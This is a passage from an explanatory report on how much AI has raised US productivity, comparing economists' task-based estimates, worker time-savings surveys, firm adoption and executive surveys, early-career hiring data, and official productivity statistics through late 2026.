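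AI raised basic earnings by $0.83 a minute on analytical tasks. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet program and emailing it, the gain was only $0.18 a minute, too little to distinguish from zero. That fits Acemoglu's suspicion that early trials overstate AI's benefits. But Merali gave people only a chat window with limited access to tools, and today's agents can operate the spreadsheet program themselves.

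For an alternative estimate, suppose that exposure stays at 19.9 percent, since the new ratings point in both directions. The profitable share is 50 percent, as in Aghion and Bunel's paper, and AI saves half of the labor, slightly more than in Merali's trial. The alternative is an illustration and not a published forecast:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Alternative for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
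| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 19.9% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| Labor saving per task | 27% | 40% | 50% |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 2.8% |

The alternative estimate is four times Acemoglu's but still less than 0.3 percentage points a year. It estimates the gains that models like today's might yield once firms use them wherever doing so is profitable. A forecast for the whole decade would also have to allow for better models, which is difficult when the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every few months.

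Much larger forecasts depend on AI spreading to many more tasks. Merali estimates that continued progress could raise US productivity by about 20 percent in ten years. For the tasks Acemoglu counts, which make up 4.6 percent of the economy, the rule would give a gain of only 2.6 percent even if AI did all the labor in them for free.

The same applies to Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Claude examined 100,000 of its own conversations and estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average without its help, and that it made them about 80 percent faster. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, Anthropic derived a gain in labor productivity of 1.8 percentage points a year, or about 1.0 after allowing for tasks that Claude does unreliably. A saving of 80 percent would only triple Acemoglu's result, to 2.1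 percent over the decade. Most of the difference arises because Anthropic's calculation assumes, as Bick and colleagues point out, that everyone uses AI for every task it suits. The 80 percent is also doubtful, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with, and a chat log doesn't show how long they spent checking the answer.

In an October 2026 interview cited in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Acemoglu acknowledged that agents had arrived sooner than expected but maintained that firms were slow to use them. In a July 2026 essay, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely within ten years. The essay gives the example of speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from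 the technology for another two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems.

### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem weights each task by what the economy spends on it now, so work that nobody pays for yet has a weight of zero. Suppose a town doesn't translate its council's minutes into five languages because it would cost $2,000 a month. If AI cuts the cost to $20 and the town starts translating them, residents are better off, but no existing task has become cheaper. The theorem leaves out new products for the same reason. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effects on the whole economy while setting aside the most important ways AI could affect it.

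Faster research may be the largest omission. When firms adopt AI for existing tasks, productivity rises to a higher level and then grows at its old rate, but if AI helps people find new ideas, the growth rate can go up and stay up. Suppose new ideas normally raise productivity by 1 percent a year and AI makes them arrive 50 percent faster. After ten years, productivity would be about 5 percent higher than otherwise, or seven times Acemoglu's total. Aghion and Bunel leave this effect out and say their estimate may therefore be too low. They also use Google DeepMind's GNoME to explain why the effect is hard to predict. The system can propose new materials by the million, but laboratories still have to make and test them.

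The formula is also a poor guide to large-scale automation. Jones and Tonetti show that a firm switches a task from people to machines when both cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve much faster than people do. A calculation that uses today's saving per task therefore misses most of automation's eventual value.

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have explored the extreme case, using scenarios in which automation starts with the simplest tasks and moves on to more complex ones. If human work has a maximum complexity, machines eventually do all of it. People's labor then no longer limits output, which can grow as fast as the economy adds machines, and wages collapse. If there are always enough harder tasks left, people keep working and wages may rise indefinitely. These scenarios are not forecasts, but they show that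 output and wages depend heavily on the tasks that remain for people, and Hulten's theorem gives no information about those tasks.

The economist William Baumol gave the best-known reason to expect the remaining tasks to hold growth back. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories need far less labor to make the same goods. Musicians' pay has to keep up with other wages, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods. If people keep buying both, a growing share of spending goes to the activities that improve least. The reverse happened in American farming, which improved quickly and went from employing about 40 percent of workers in 1900 to fewer than 2 percent now. Even a huge improvement in tractors would therefore barely affect GDP today.

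The work that AI makes cheaper would shrink as a share of the economy in the same way. If AI cuts the cost of half of all work by 90 percent, and people want the two halves in fixed proportions, the cheaper half falls from 50 to 9 percent of total costs. A second 90 percent cut would save only about 8 percent of total costs, compared with 45 percent for the first.

Research may follow this pattern too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Charles Jones in which research steps that are hard to improve limit how many more ideas AI can produce. It also describes a recent model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks, if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Baumol's argument is decisive only while AI can't do some tasks and people can't easily do without them. Nobody has measured how long this will last, and forecasters who disagree about it can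 reach opposite conclusions from the same benchmark scores.

### From hours saved to productivity

A more direct way to estimate AI's current effect is to ask workers how much time it saves them. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt and Harvard survey workers every quarter. They ask those who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and they count everyone else as having saved no time.

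Time savings from generative AI equaled 2.17 percent of all hours worked in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.41 percent at the end of 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. That is about 52 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users.

The economists estimate productivity gains by putting the time savings into a standard model of production, together with data on hours and wages. In such a model, an hour saved by a highly paid worker counts for more, and output rises by less than the effective amount of labor because it also depends on capital. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimated a gain of 1.1 percent from the late-2024 data. The estimate rose to 1.3 percent when the savings reached 1.6 percent of hours in 2025, according to Quality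 Digest. If the ratio of productivity gains to hours saved has stayed the same, the newest figure for hours saved implies that AI has raised labor productivity by about 1.7 percent since ChatGPT appeared, or roughly half a percentage point a year.

The survey also provides a check on Acemoglu's inputs. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used generative AI during 6.3 percent of their hours in the second quarter of 2026. If the 2.2 percent of hours they saved came from those tasks, the tasks would have taken 8.5 out of roughly every 100 hours without AI. AI therefore cut the time they took by about 26 percent, close to Acemoglu's 27 percent. But AI already assists with about 8 percent of work, whereas Acemoglu assumed 4.6 percent over the whole decade. Multiplying the reported savings by labor's share of 57 percent gives 1.2 percent, which is more than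 Acemoglu's ten-year total.

So if workers are right about how much time they save, the 2024 forecast was too low. They may well be wrong, as the developers in METR's study were. If only half of the reported savings were real, the gain would be 0.6 percent, which is still most of the gain Acemoglu forecast for a decade, in less than four years. The survey's answers range from less than one hour saved to more than four, so people whom AI slowed down can't report it. But the survey also groups someone whose agents save 20 hours a week with someone who saves five, and it misses AI features that people use without noticing.

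More people are saving time with AI, but the average saving per user seems to have barely grown. In late 2024 users reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used AI for their job in the past week, and dividing the 2.17 percent saving among them gives about 5.5 percent each. Over the same period METR's time horizons grew more than tenfold. Newer users may lower the average because they use AI less intensively, and the survey's top category doesn't show how large the biggest savings are. But Bick and colleagues also find that the weekly hours users spend with AI at work have stayed flat. Merali's trial suggests a possible reason. Models' work on their own improved with each generation, but the work people did with their help did not, perhaps because people stop once a result is good enough.

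Heavier use also brings smaller returns. Across groups of workers, the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* finds that a 10 percentage point increase in the share of time spent using AI is associated with only a 1.7 point increase in time saved. If that pattern held for the whole workforce, raising AI use from 6.3 to 16.3 percent of hours would increase the savings from 2.2 to about 3.9 percent. This is a rough guide at best, because workers in different occupations use AI for different things.

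Saved time also has to become output before it can raise productivity. An employee who finishes a report an hour early helps the firm produce more only if there is other useful work to do in that hour. Workers also turn some of the saved time into leisure on the job, which adds nothing to GDP, according to Quality Digest. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reports that in Denmark, where researchers can link chatbot use to administrative records, adoption had only small effects on earnings and hours.

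## How firms use AI, what they report and whom they hire

AI's effect on national economic statistics depends partly on how firms use it. Even the share of firms that use AI is hard to measure. Recent estimates for US businesses range from less than a fifth to more than three quarters.

### Adoption rates and why they differ

The official estimate of how many businesses use AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, as the programmer Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Between September 21 and October 4, 2026, 24.6 percent of businesses said they used AI, up from 17.3 percent eleven months earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

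These rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 18 percent, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could answer yes to this broader question. The new wording raised the measured rate about as much as the next eleven months of growth did. On October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with an explanation that this used to be called AI. The 24.6 percent is the last figure from before that change.

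Other surveys give very different answers even for the same months. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyze the Census data, Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, sets them beside a survey of workers, and Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, questioned senior executives:

| Share of | When | Rate | Source |
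|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in a business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US firms using any AI technology, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Yotzov and colleagues |

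Weighting by employment counts a firm with 1,000 workers a hundred times as much as a firm with 10. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and don't use AI, while a tenth has 910 and does. Then only 10 percent of firms use AI, but 91 percent of employees work for one that does. The actual gap between the two measures is smaller because many large firms also report not using AI. Over the six survey rounds to October 2026, an average of 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with between 21 and 24 percent of those with fewer than 50.

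Even with both figures weighted by employment, the executives' 78 percent is 46 points higher than the Census rate, partly because their survey defined AI use more broadly. The executives could pick from a list that included machine learning for data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and the survey didn't limit use to the past two weeks. Across all four countries in the survey, 69 percent of firms used something on the list, but only 41 percent used language models to generate text.

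The people who answer also differ. Yotzov and colleagues recruited most of their executives through central banks and suspect that Census respondents often know less about their firm's use of AI. But an executive who personally uses ChatGPT may be quick to say that the firm uses AI.

Payment records show that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data appear to come from Ramp, a business payment card company whose customers may not resemble American businesses in general.

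The rates weighted by employment are more useful than simple counts of firms for judging effects on productivity. But they still include all of a firm's employees even if only one of them uses AI.

### How much firms use it

In the four-country survey, 28 percent of executives didn't use AI in a typical week, 41 percent used it for up to an hour, 24 percent for one to five hours and 7 percent for more than five hours. Yotzov and colleagues count these answers as 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours, which gives an average of about 1.5 hours a week. US employees who answered the same question reported about 1.8 hours, or around 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

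Use is growing, though. The average for British executives rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year. Hours are also becoming a worse measure of how heavily people use AI, because someone can spend ten minutes instructing an agent that then runs all afternoon.

Spending also points to light use. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 US financial executives, conducted around the end of 2025 in a project linked to the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. The median firm with fewer than 500 workers expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm expected to spend $300,000. Median spending per employee was $357 a year at the smaller firms and $258 at the larger ones. That is roughly $20 to $30 a month, about the price of one basic subscription. Most of the money goes to subscriptions,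 services and training, and little to building systems around the firm's own work.

Light use would be unsurprising if AI could do little of the work. Somerstep and colleagues tried to compare AI's use with its capability in each occupation. To measure use, they took 3.2 million publicly available ChatGPT exchanges, kept 1.7 million unique English conversations, and used a language model to pick out about 790,000 related to work. They matched these to tasks in O\*NET, a US database of what people in each occupation do. Only 0.4 percent of occupations showed AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks.

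Somerstep and colleagues measured capability with their simulated office jobs. In nine occupations that appear often in the conversations, an agent could do a larger share of the jobs than people's actual use would suggest. The researchers conclude that people use agents for less than agents can already do.

However, the comparison is biased toward that conclusion. The conversations are with versions of ChatGPT going back to GPT-3.5, while the agent ran on a model from 2026. The agent could also operate other programs, while the people in the conversations had a chat window. And the agent got credit for following the right sequence of steps even though it often got individual commands wrong. So some of the apparently unused capability may produce work that no employer would accept.

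### What 6,000 executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. In the United States, 78 percent of firms used AI, compared with 71 percent in the United Kingdom, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia.

More than 90 percent of the executives said that AI had not changed the number of people they employed over the past three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as the volume of sales per employee. In the February abstract, Yotzov and colleagues wrote only that "over 80%" saw no impact on employment or productivity, but in March they changed this to nine in ten.

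The average effect counts a small effect as 2.5 percent, a large one as 7.5 percent and no impact as zero. On this basis, AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent over three years and left employment almost unchanged. But an executive can hardly notice a half-percent gain from AI in sales per employee over three years. If every firm that reported no gain had actually gained that much, the average would be about 0.7 percent.

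AI featured in 15.6 percent of the sentences about productivity on companies' earnings calls in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.5 percent three years earlier, according to a St. Louis Fed analysis described in IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. Yet that November, 91 percent of the US executives in the survey said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity. The contrast may be partly because companies that hold earnings calls tend to be large, and large firms use AI more, but executives can also use the calls to impress investors.

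The executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 percent, cut employment by 0.7 percent and increase output by 0.8 percent. US executives expect a productivity gain of 2.3 percent and a 1.2 percent cut in employment. US employees predict a smaller productivity gain of 0.9 percent, but expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

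The average executive's forecast amounts to about half a percentage point a year, much closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to Acemoglu's, although the executives' forecast is for sales per employee and the economists' estimates are for total factor productivity. Executives' forecasts have some predictive value. In one comparison of earlier sales growth forecasts with actual growth, Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that had forecast 10 points more growth than others went on to grow about 5 points faster.

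It is probably easier to forecast whether a firm will use AI than what AI will do for it. TechInformed, describing a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that in late 2025 just over 20 percent of US businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did. But the study found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

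### Two productivity figures from the same finance chiefs

Baslandze and colleagues obtained two quite different productivity gains from the same survey. When they asked directly how AI had changed output per worker in 2025, the average answer was a gain of 1.8 percent, as they report in *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). They also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and used those answers to calculate an implied gain:

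implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

At firms with fewer than 500 workers, AI raised revenue by an average of 0.54 percent and lowered employment by 0.01 percent, which implies that output per worker rose by 0.55 percent. Finance chiefs at those firms reported a rise of 1.67 percent. At larger firms, the implied gain is 1.05 percent and the reported gain is 2.10 percent. For the whole sample, the implied gain is about 0.6 percent, a third of the reported gain.

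Neither figure comes from company accounts. The finance chiefs had to estimate how much revenue their firms would have earned without AI. That is at least as hard as judging one's own speed, which the developers in METR's study got wrong.

Since AI hardly changed employment, almost all of the implied gain comes from revenue. If a firm's accountants close the books two days earlier but its employment and revenue don't change, the firm's implied gain is zero.

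Baslandze and colleagues think that the revenue probably comes later, that sales figures don't yet reflect better quality, and that people still spend much of their time with AI on experiments and learning. Economists call this kind of delay a productivity J-curve. In all four sectors the researchers examined, the gain that finance chiefs reported for 2025 closely matches the implied gain they expected for 2026, as it would if revenue lagged by a year. But the 2026 figures were forecasts by the same people, so the two could also match because the finance chiefs were too optimistic about AI.

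Competition can also keep revenue down. Suppose AI lets every tax adviser prepare twice as many returns, competition halves the price, and customers buy twice as many. Each adviser's revenue stays the same, so the firms' implied gain is zero, although their customers are better off.

The implied gain can also overstate the gain to the national economy. It was highest at firms that wanted AI mainly to improve their products or reach more customers. If a furniture shop uses AI to write better advertisements and wins customers from a competitor, its revenue per worker rises while the competitor's falls.

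How researchers phrase the question probably matters too. US executives in the four-country survey thought AI had raised sales per employee by less than 0.3 percent in three years. The finance chiefs' answers about revenue and staff imply a gain of 0.6 percent in 2025 alone, and their answers about output per worker imply 1.8 percent for the same year. The surveys had different samples and answer scales, so wording can't be the only cause. But the finance chiefs evidently saw more improvement in their employees' work than in their firms' sales.

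### From a saved hour to more output

Checking AI's work takes up part of the time it saves, as the 109-minute reviews in GDPval showed, but skipping the check can do more harm. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, recall a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants did a task that was beyond the AI of the time. Those who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the task right than those who didn't. A more recent model might handle that task, but people who can't tell which tasks are beyond a model still face the same risk.

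Involving a person also doesn't guarantee that the details get checked. In Somerstep and colleagues' tests, the agent followed the overall workflow better when a simulated user guided it and answered its questions, but it also made more mistakes in individual commands and more claims that its data did not support.

Bottlenecks also limit some of the gains from AI. If an insurance clerk drafts decisions on claims twice as fast with AI but a manager still approves them once a week, customers don't get their money any sooner. The clearest example from actual firms is the study cited earlier, in which software developers wrote much more code but did not increase their software releases in proportion.

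Cho and colleagues represent such obstacles with a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces AI's contribution. It is the product of two other factors, which represent how well the firm's structure and its incentives suit the use of AI. With made-up values of 0.7 and 0.6, for example, 42 percent of the potential contribution would remain. Cho and colleagues present no new data and don't estimate these values for real firms, so the formula clarifies their argument but doesn't test it.

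AI can also improve work without raising what the customer pays. In Merali's trial, expert graders gave higher marks to work that people had done with AI. A client on a fixed fee would get that better work without adding to the consultant's revenue. The finance chiefs also reported that AI had improved the speed and accuracy of decisions in 2025, by about 2 percent at smaller firms and 1.6 percent at larger ones. Better decisions may eventually raise profits, but firms can't bill customers for them.

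The remaining hours often come in pieces too small to use. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of workers who had used AI in the past week said they would have needed less than an extra hour to finish that week's work without it, and 31 percent said one to two extra hours. If 40 people in an office each save an hour a week, they save one full-time employee's hours, but nobody's job has become unnecessary. The firm gains only if it gives them more work or doesn't replace the next person who leaves.

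### What AI companies' revenue shows

The companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast, and Carollo and colleagues find that these companies now account for a noticeable fraction of the US software industry's gross output. Firms and consumers are evidently willing to pay for AI, which is better evidence that they value it than the number of free accounts is.

But firms don't need to gain much from AI to justify what most of them spend. At $357 a year, AI pays for itself if an employee who costs the firm $80,000 becomes about 0.45 percent more productive. Spending at that level makes sense whether the true gain is 0.6 percent or 1.8 percent, so we can't use it to judge which of the finance chiefs' figures is more accurate. If a firm is still experimenting, its spending reflects what it hopes to gain. A renewal after a year of use is stronger evidence of a real gain, though some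 firms may renew because they are afraid of falling behind.

Revenue can also overstate AI's contribution to output. If an insurer pays $100 for a coding assistant, and the assistant's maker pays $60 of that to the company that supplies the model, the two sellers report a total of $160 in revenue, although the insurer spent only $100. Some AI revenue also comes from start-ups that are spending their investors' money and have yet to make a profit.

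Yet revenue can fall far short of the benefit to customers. If a service saves a firm $10,000 a year and competition cuts its annual price from $1,000 to $100, the seller earns less, while the firm's net benefit grows from $9,000 to $9,900. AI companies' revenue therefore shows that many customers expect AI to be worth its price, but it doesn't measure how much output they gain.

### Hiring and early-career workers

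Employers' reports suggest that AI has not yet made large numbers of workers unnecessary. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease, and 95.7 percent no change. Tabarrok points out that the answers were much the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

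The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected somewhat more change in 2026. Their answers imply that AI will reduce US employment by about 500,000 jobs, or less than 0.4 percent of the workforce (95 percent confidence interval roughly 260,000 to 740,000). Large firms expected to cut jobs, while smaller ones expected to add a few. The finance chiefs also expected the share of employees in routine clerical work to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028.

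Small overall changes can hide larger losses among particular groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records and found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, though not in the workforce as a whole. In the August 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for events that affected whole firms.

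Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found much smaller effects using Danish records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Yotzov and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that AI had a very limited impact on the Danish labor market in 2024.

Both findings may be right. Suppose young workers in highly exposed occupations make up 2 percent of a country's workforce. If their employment falls by 13 percent and nothing else changes, total employment falls by 0.26 percent. The Danish records show only small effects on earnings and hours, but these measures are better at revealing changes among people who have jobs than among those whom nobody hired. The American data also run into 2025, when models were better and more firms used them, and the two countries' labor markets differ.

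Firms' plans suggest why young people might feel the effects first. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people rather than from more employees leaving. Reduced hiring can keep new graduates out of a firm while hardly affecting its long-standing employees.

A hiring freeze unrelated to AI would have the same effect. US interest rates rose steeply from 2022, and many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The adjustment for whole firms removes some of this effect, because it compares different groups of employees within the same firm. It can't remove all of it, because a company that had hired too many programmers would stop recruiting junior programmers but continue to recruit junior salespeople, and the data would look as though AI were responsible.

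The measure of exposure is another weakness. The survey of American workers by Bick and colleagues showed that exposure scores explain only about half of the differences in AI use between occupations. A fall in junior hiring would be more convincing evidence of AI's effect if it were largest at the firms that use AI most for the tasks juniors used to do.

The evidence from 2026 is still inconclusive. In an analysis mostly completed in June, Carollo and colleagues find some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but think most of the transition is probably still to come. Freelancers may have been affected earlier, because clients can stop hiring them from one project to the next. Teutloff and colleagues (2025), cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that demand for freelance work fell after the launch of ChatGPT, particularly for tasks that AI can take over.

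Employment is an unreliable measure of how useful AI is. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, even if AI can't do it yet. Large productivity gains can also leave employment unchanged. If a software company's programmers become 10 percent more productive and it sells 10 percent more software, it needs the same number of programmers.

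## What productivity statistics show and what they can miss

National productivity statistics compare what businesses produced with the hours people worked, so unlike the executives' estimates, they don't depend on guesses about how firms would have done without AI. But they don't show why productivity changed, and US productivity has grown fast enough in recent years that economists disagree about how much of that growth came from AI.

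### What one quarter proves

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) computes labor productivity by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of hours worked. The hours include those of business owners and unpaid family members. The headline figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, general government, nonprofit organizations and private households. For small changes,

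growth of labor productivity ≈ growth of output − growth of hours.

Labor productivity, or output per hour, grew at an annualized rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020. Output grew at the same 4.9 percent rate while hours did not change. Within the quarter, output per hour rose by about 1.2 percent, which would amount to 4.9 percent if growth continued at that pace for a year.

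On November 5 the agency had published a rate of 3.6 percent for the same quarter, and it announced the higher figure on December 8. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) links the change to GDP growth, which government statisticians had raised from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. The quarter's productivity growth, not annualized, went from about 0.9 to 1.2 percent. A correction of 0.3 percent of one quarter's output, which reflected no new information about AI, was therefore enough to turn a good quarter into the best in six years.

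Revisions can also lower an estimate. The agency's figure for productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 fell from 2.8 percent in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* to 1.8 percent in FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), both trade publications that relay its releases. Even final figures swing widely from quarter to quarter. According to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), GDP growth was 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. AI adoption can't explain these swings, since firms did not take up AI in the spring and drop it by the end of the year.

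Longer periods are more informative. Labor productivity grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019. Output per hour is now about 5 percent higher than it would be at the old pace. But average growth since 1947 is 2.2 percent a year, so current growth is fast only compared with the slow years before the pandemic.

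The count of hours is also uncertain. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) points out that many businesses include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they give the BLS but leave them out of their reports to state unemployment insurance programs, which require names and Social Security numbers. The BLS uses the state reports to correct its employment figures. If the share of hours missing from the data had grown by 1 percentage point over three years, productivity growth would be overstated by about 0.3 points a year. That would be a large part of the 0.8-point pickup, but nobody knows whether the actual error is close to that size.

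### How much credit AI gets

Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, attribute the pickup mostly to factors older than the spread of generative AI. Chad Syverson, a productivity economist at the University of Chicago, writes in a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group that labor productivity grew by about 2.2 percent a year from mid-2022, after the pandemic's distortions had passed, up from about 1.5 percent in the 2010s. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Syverson notes that Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which fits the start of the pickup better, because output per hour rises when people move from struggling firms to thriving ones, even without new technology.

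Given the timing, AI probably didn't start the acceleration, but it could have helped sustain it. If AI had become the main cause, productivity growth should have risen as more people used AI. Instead, annual growth fell from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in 2025, and was 2.4 percent over the latest four quarters. AI's contribution may still have grown while the post-pandemic boost faded, but we can't tell from the national total whether it did.

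*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Yicai, cites Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Furman estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, roughly a tenth of the additional 5 percent. The St. Louis Fed's worker survey implied a gain of about 1.7 percent since ChatGPT appeared, or a third of the additional 5 percent, but only if workers are right about the time they save and use all of it productively. Furman's best guess is that growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, not the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

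Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, find a much larger effect and conclude that AI is already materially affecting official productivity figures. They estimate that software products and software research and development contributed half of US labor productivity growth from 2017 to 2024, and half of its 1.2-point acceleration compared with 2012 to 2017. However, they infer AI's effect from software's contribution, and most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't show how much large language models have contributed. A warehouse program from 2018, for example, may have raised productivity without containing anything that people now call AI.

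The definition matters so much because the US national accounts have no separate line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, therefore estimates the effect indirectly. In its main model, AI raises productivity and saves inputs. The results are less robust in a second version, which makes different assumptions about when AI became pervasive.

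### More equipment, harder work or better methods

Labor productivity can rise for reasons that have little to do with better technology, so economists split its growth into parts:

growth of labor productivity ≈ contribution of capital per hour + contribution of workers' skills + growth of total factor productivity

For 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts these parts at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, which add up to the year's 2.2 percent, allowing for rounding. In 2024, total factor productivity contributed 1.5 of the 3.0 points.

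Some of what remains after subtracting capital and skills reflects how intensively businesses use their workers and equipment, which economists call utilization. A restaurant that serves 20 percent more meals on a busy night with the same cooks and ovens has higher output per hour, but its technology has not improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco subtracts changes in utilization from total factor productivity growth, which should bring the result closer to a measure of technology. The bank has to estimate these changes because no statistical agency records how hard people work.

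Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, uses this series to explain the recent strength. Investment and utilization together contributed 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth from early 2023 to mid-2026, nearly twice their earlier contribution. Total factor productivity grew only slightly faster than before:

| Measure | Recent growth per year | Earlier growth per year |
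|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2.3% (late 2019 to late 2026) | 1.5% (2007–2019) |
| Labor productivity, Li | 2.5% (2023 to mid-2026) | 1.5% (2005–2022) |
| Total factor productivity, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1.0% (2019–2025) | 0.6% (2007–2019) |
| Total factor productivity adjusted for utilization, Li | 0.7% (2023 to mid-2026) | 0.5% (2005–2022) |

In the San Francisco figures, total factor productivity accounts for only a fifth of the 1-point pickup in labor productivity. In the BLS figures, it accounts for more than half of a somewhat smaller pickup, but those figures cover different years and don't adjust for utilization.

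The most recent adjusted figures are worse. In the four quarters to mid-2026, total factor productivity grew by 1.1 percent before the adjustment and fell by 0.42 percent after it, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Economists who doubt that AI is raising productivity rely heavily on such numbers. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) writes that an earlier reading of 0.2 percent is hardly a sign of "something big". Frey calls this figure labor productivity but links to the bank's page on total factor productivity. In the Yicai article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculates that growth in total factor productivity explains none of the labor productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 and turned negative in 2026.

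Mihov's claim about 2024 is hard to reconcile with the BLS figures, in which total factor productivity supplied half of that year's growth. Reconciling them would require a large adjustment for utilization or a different method. The adjusted series also implies that the efficiency with which American businesses turn labor and capital into output fell at an annualized rate of more than 2 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Efficiency rarely falls that quickly, so errors in the estimates probably explain much of the decline. The series also stops before the strong third quarter.

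Weak total factor productivity is good evidence that AI has not yet made the whole economy much more efficient, but it does not rule out a gain as small as Furman's. That gain, half a point over almost seven years, is less than 0.1 points a year, while adjusted quarterly rates in the San Francisco series ranged from −2.2 to +2.4 percent within a single year.

### Comparing industries

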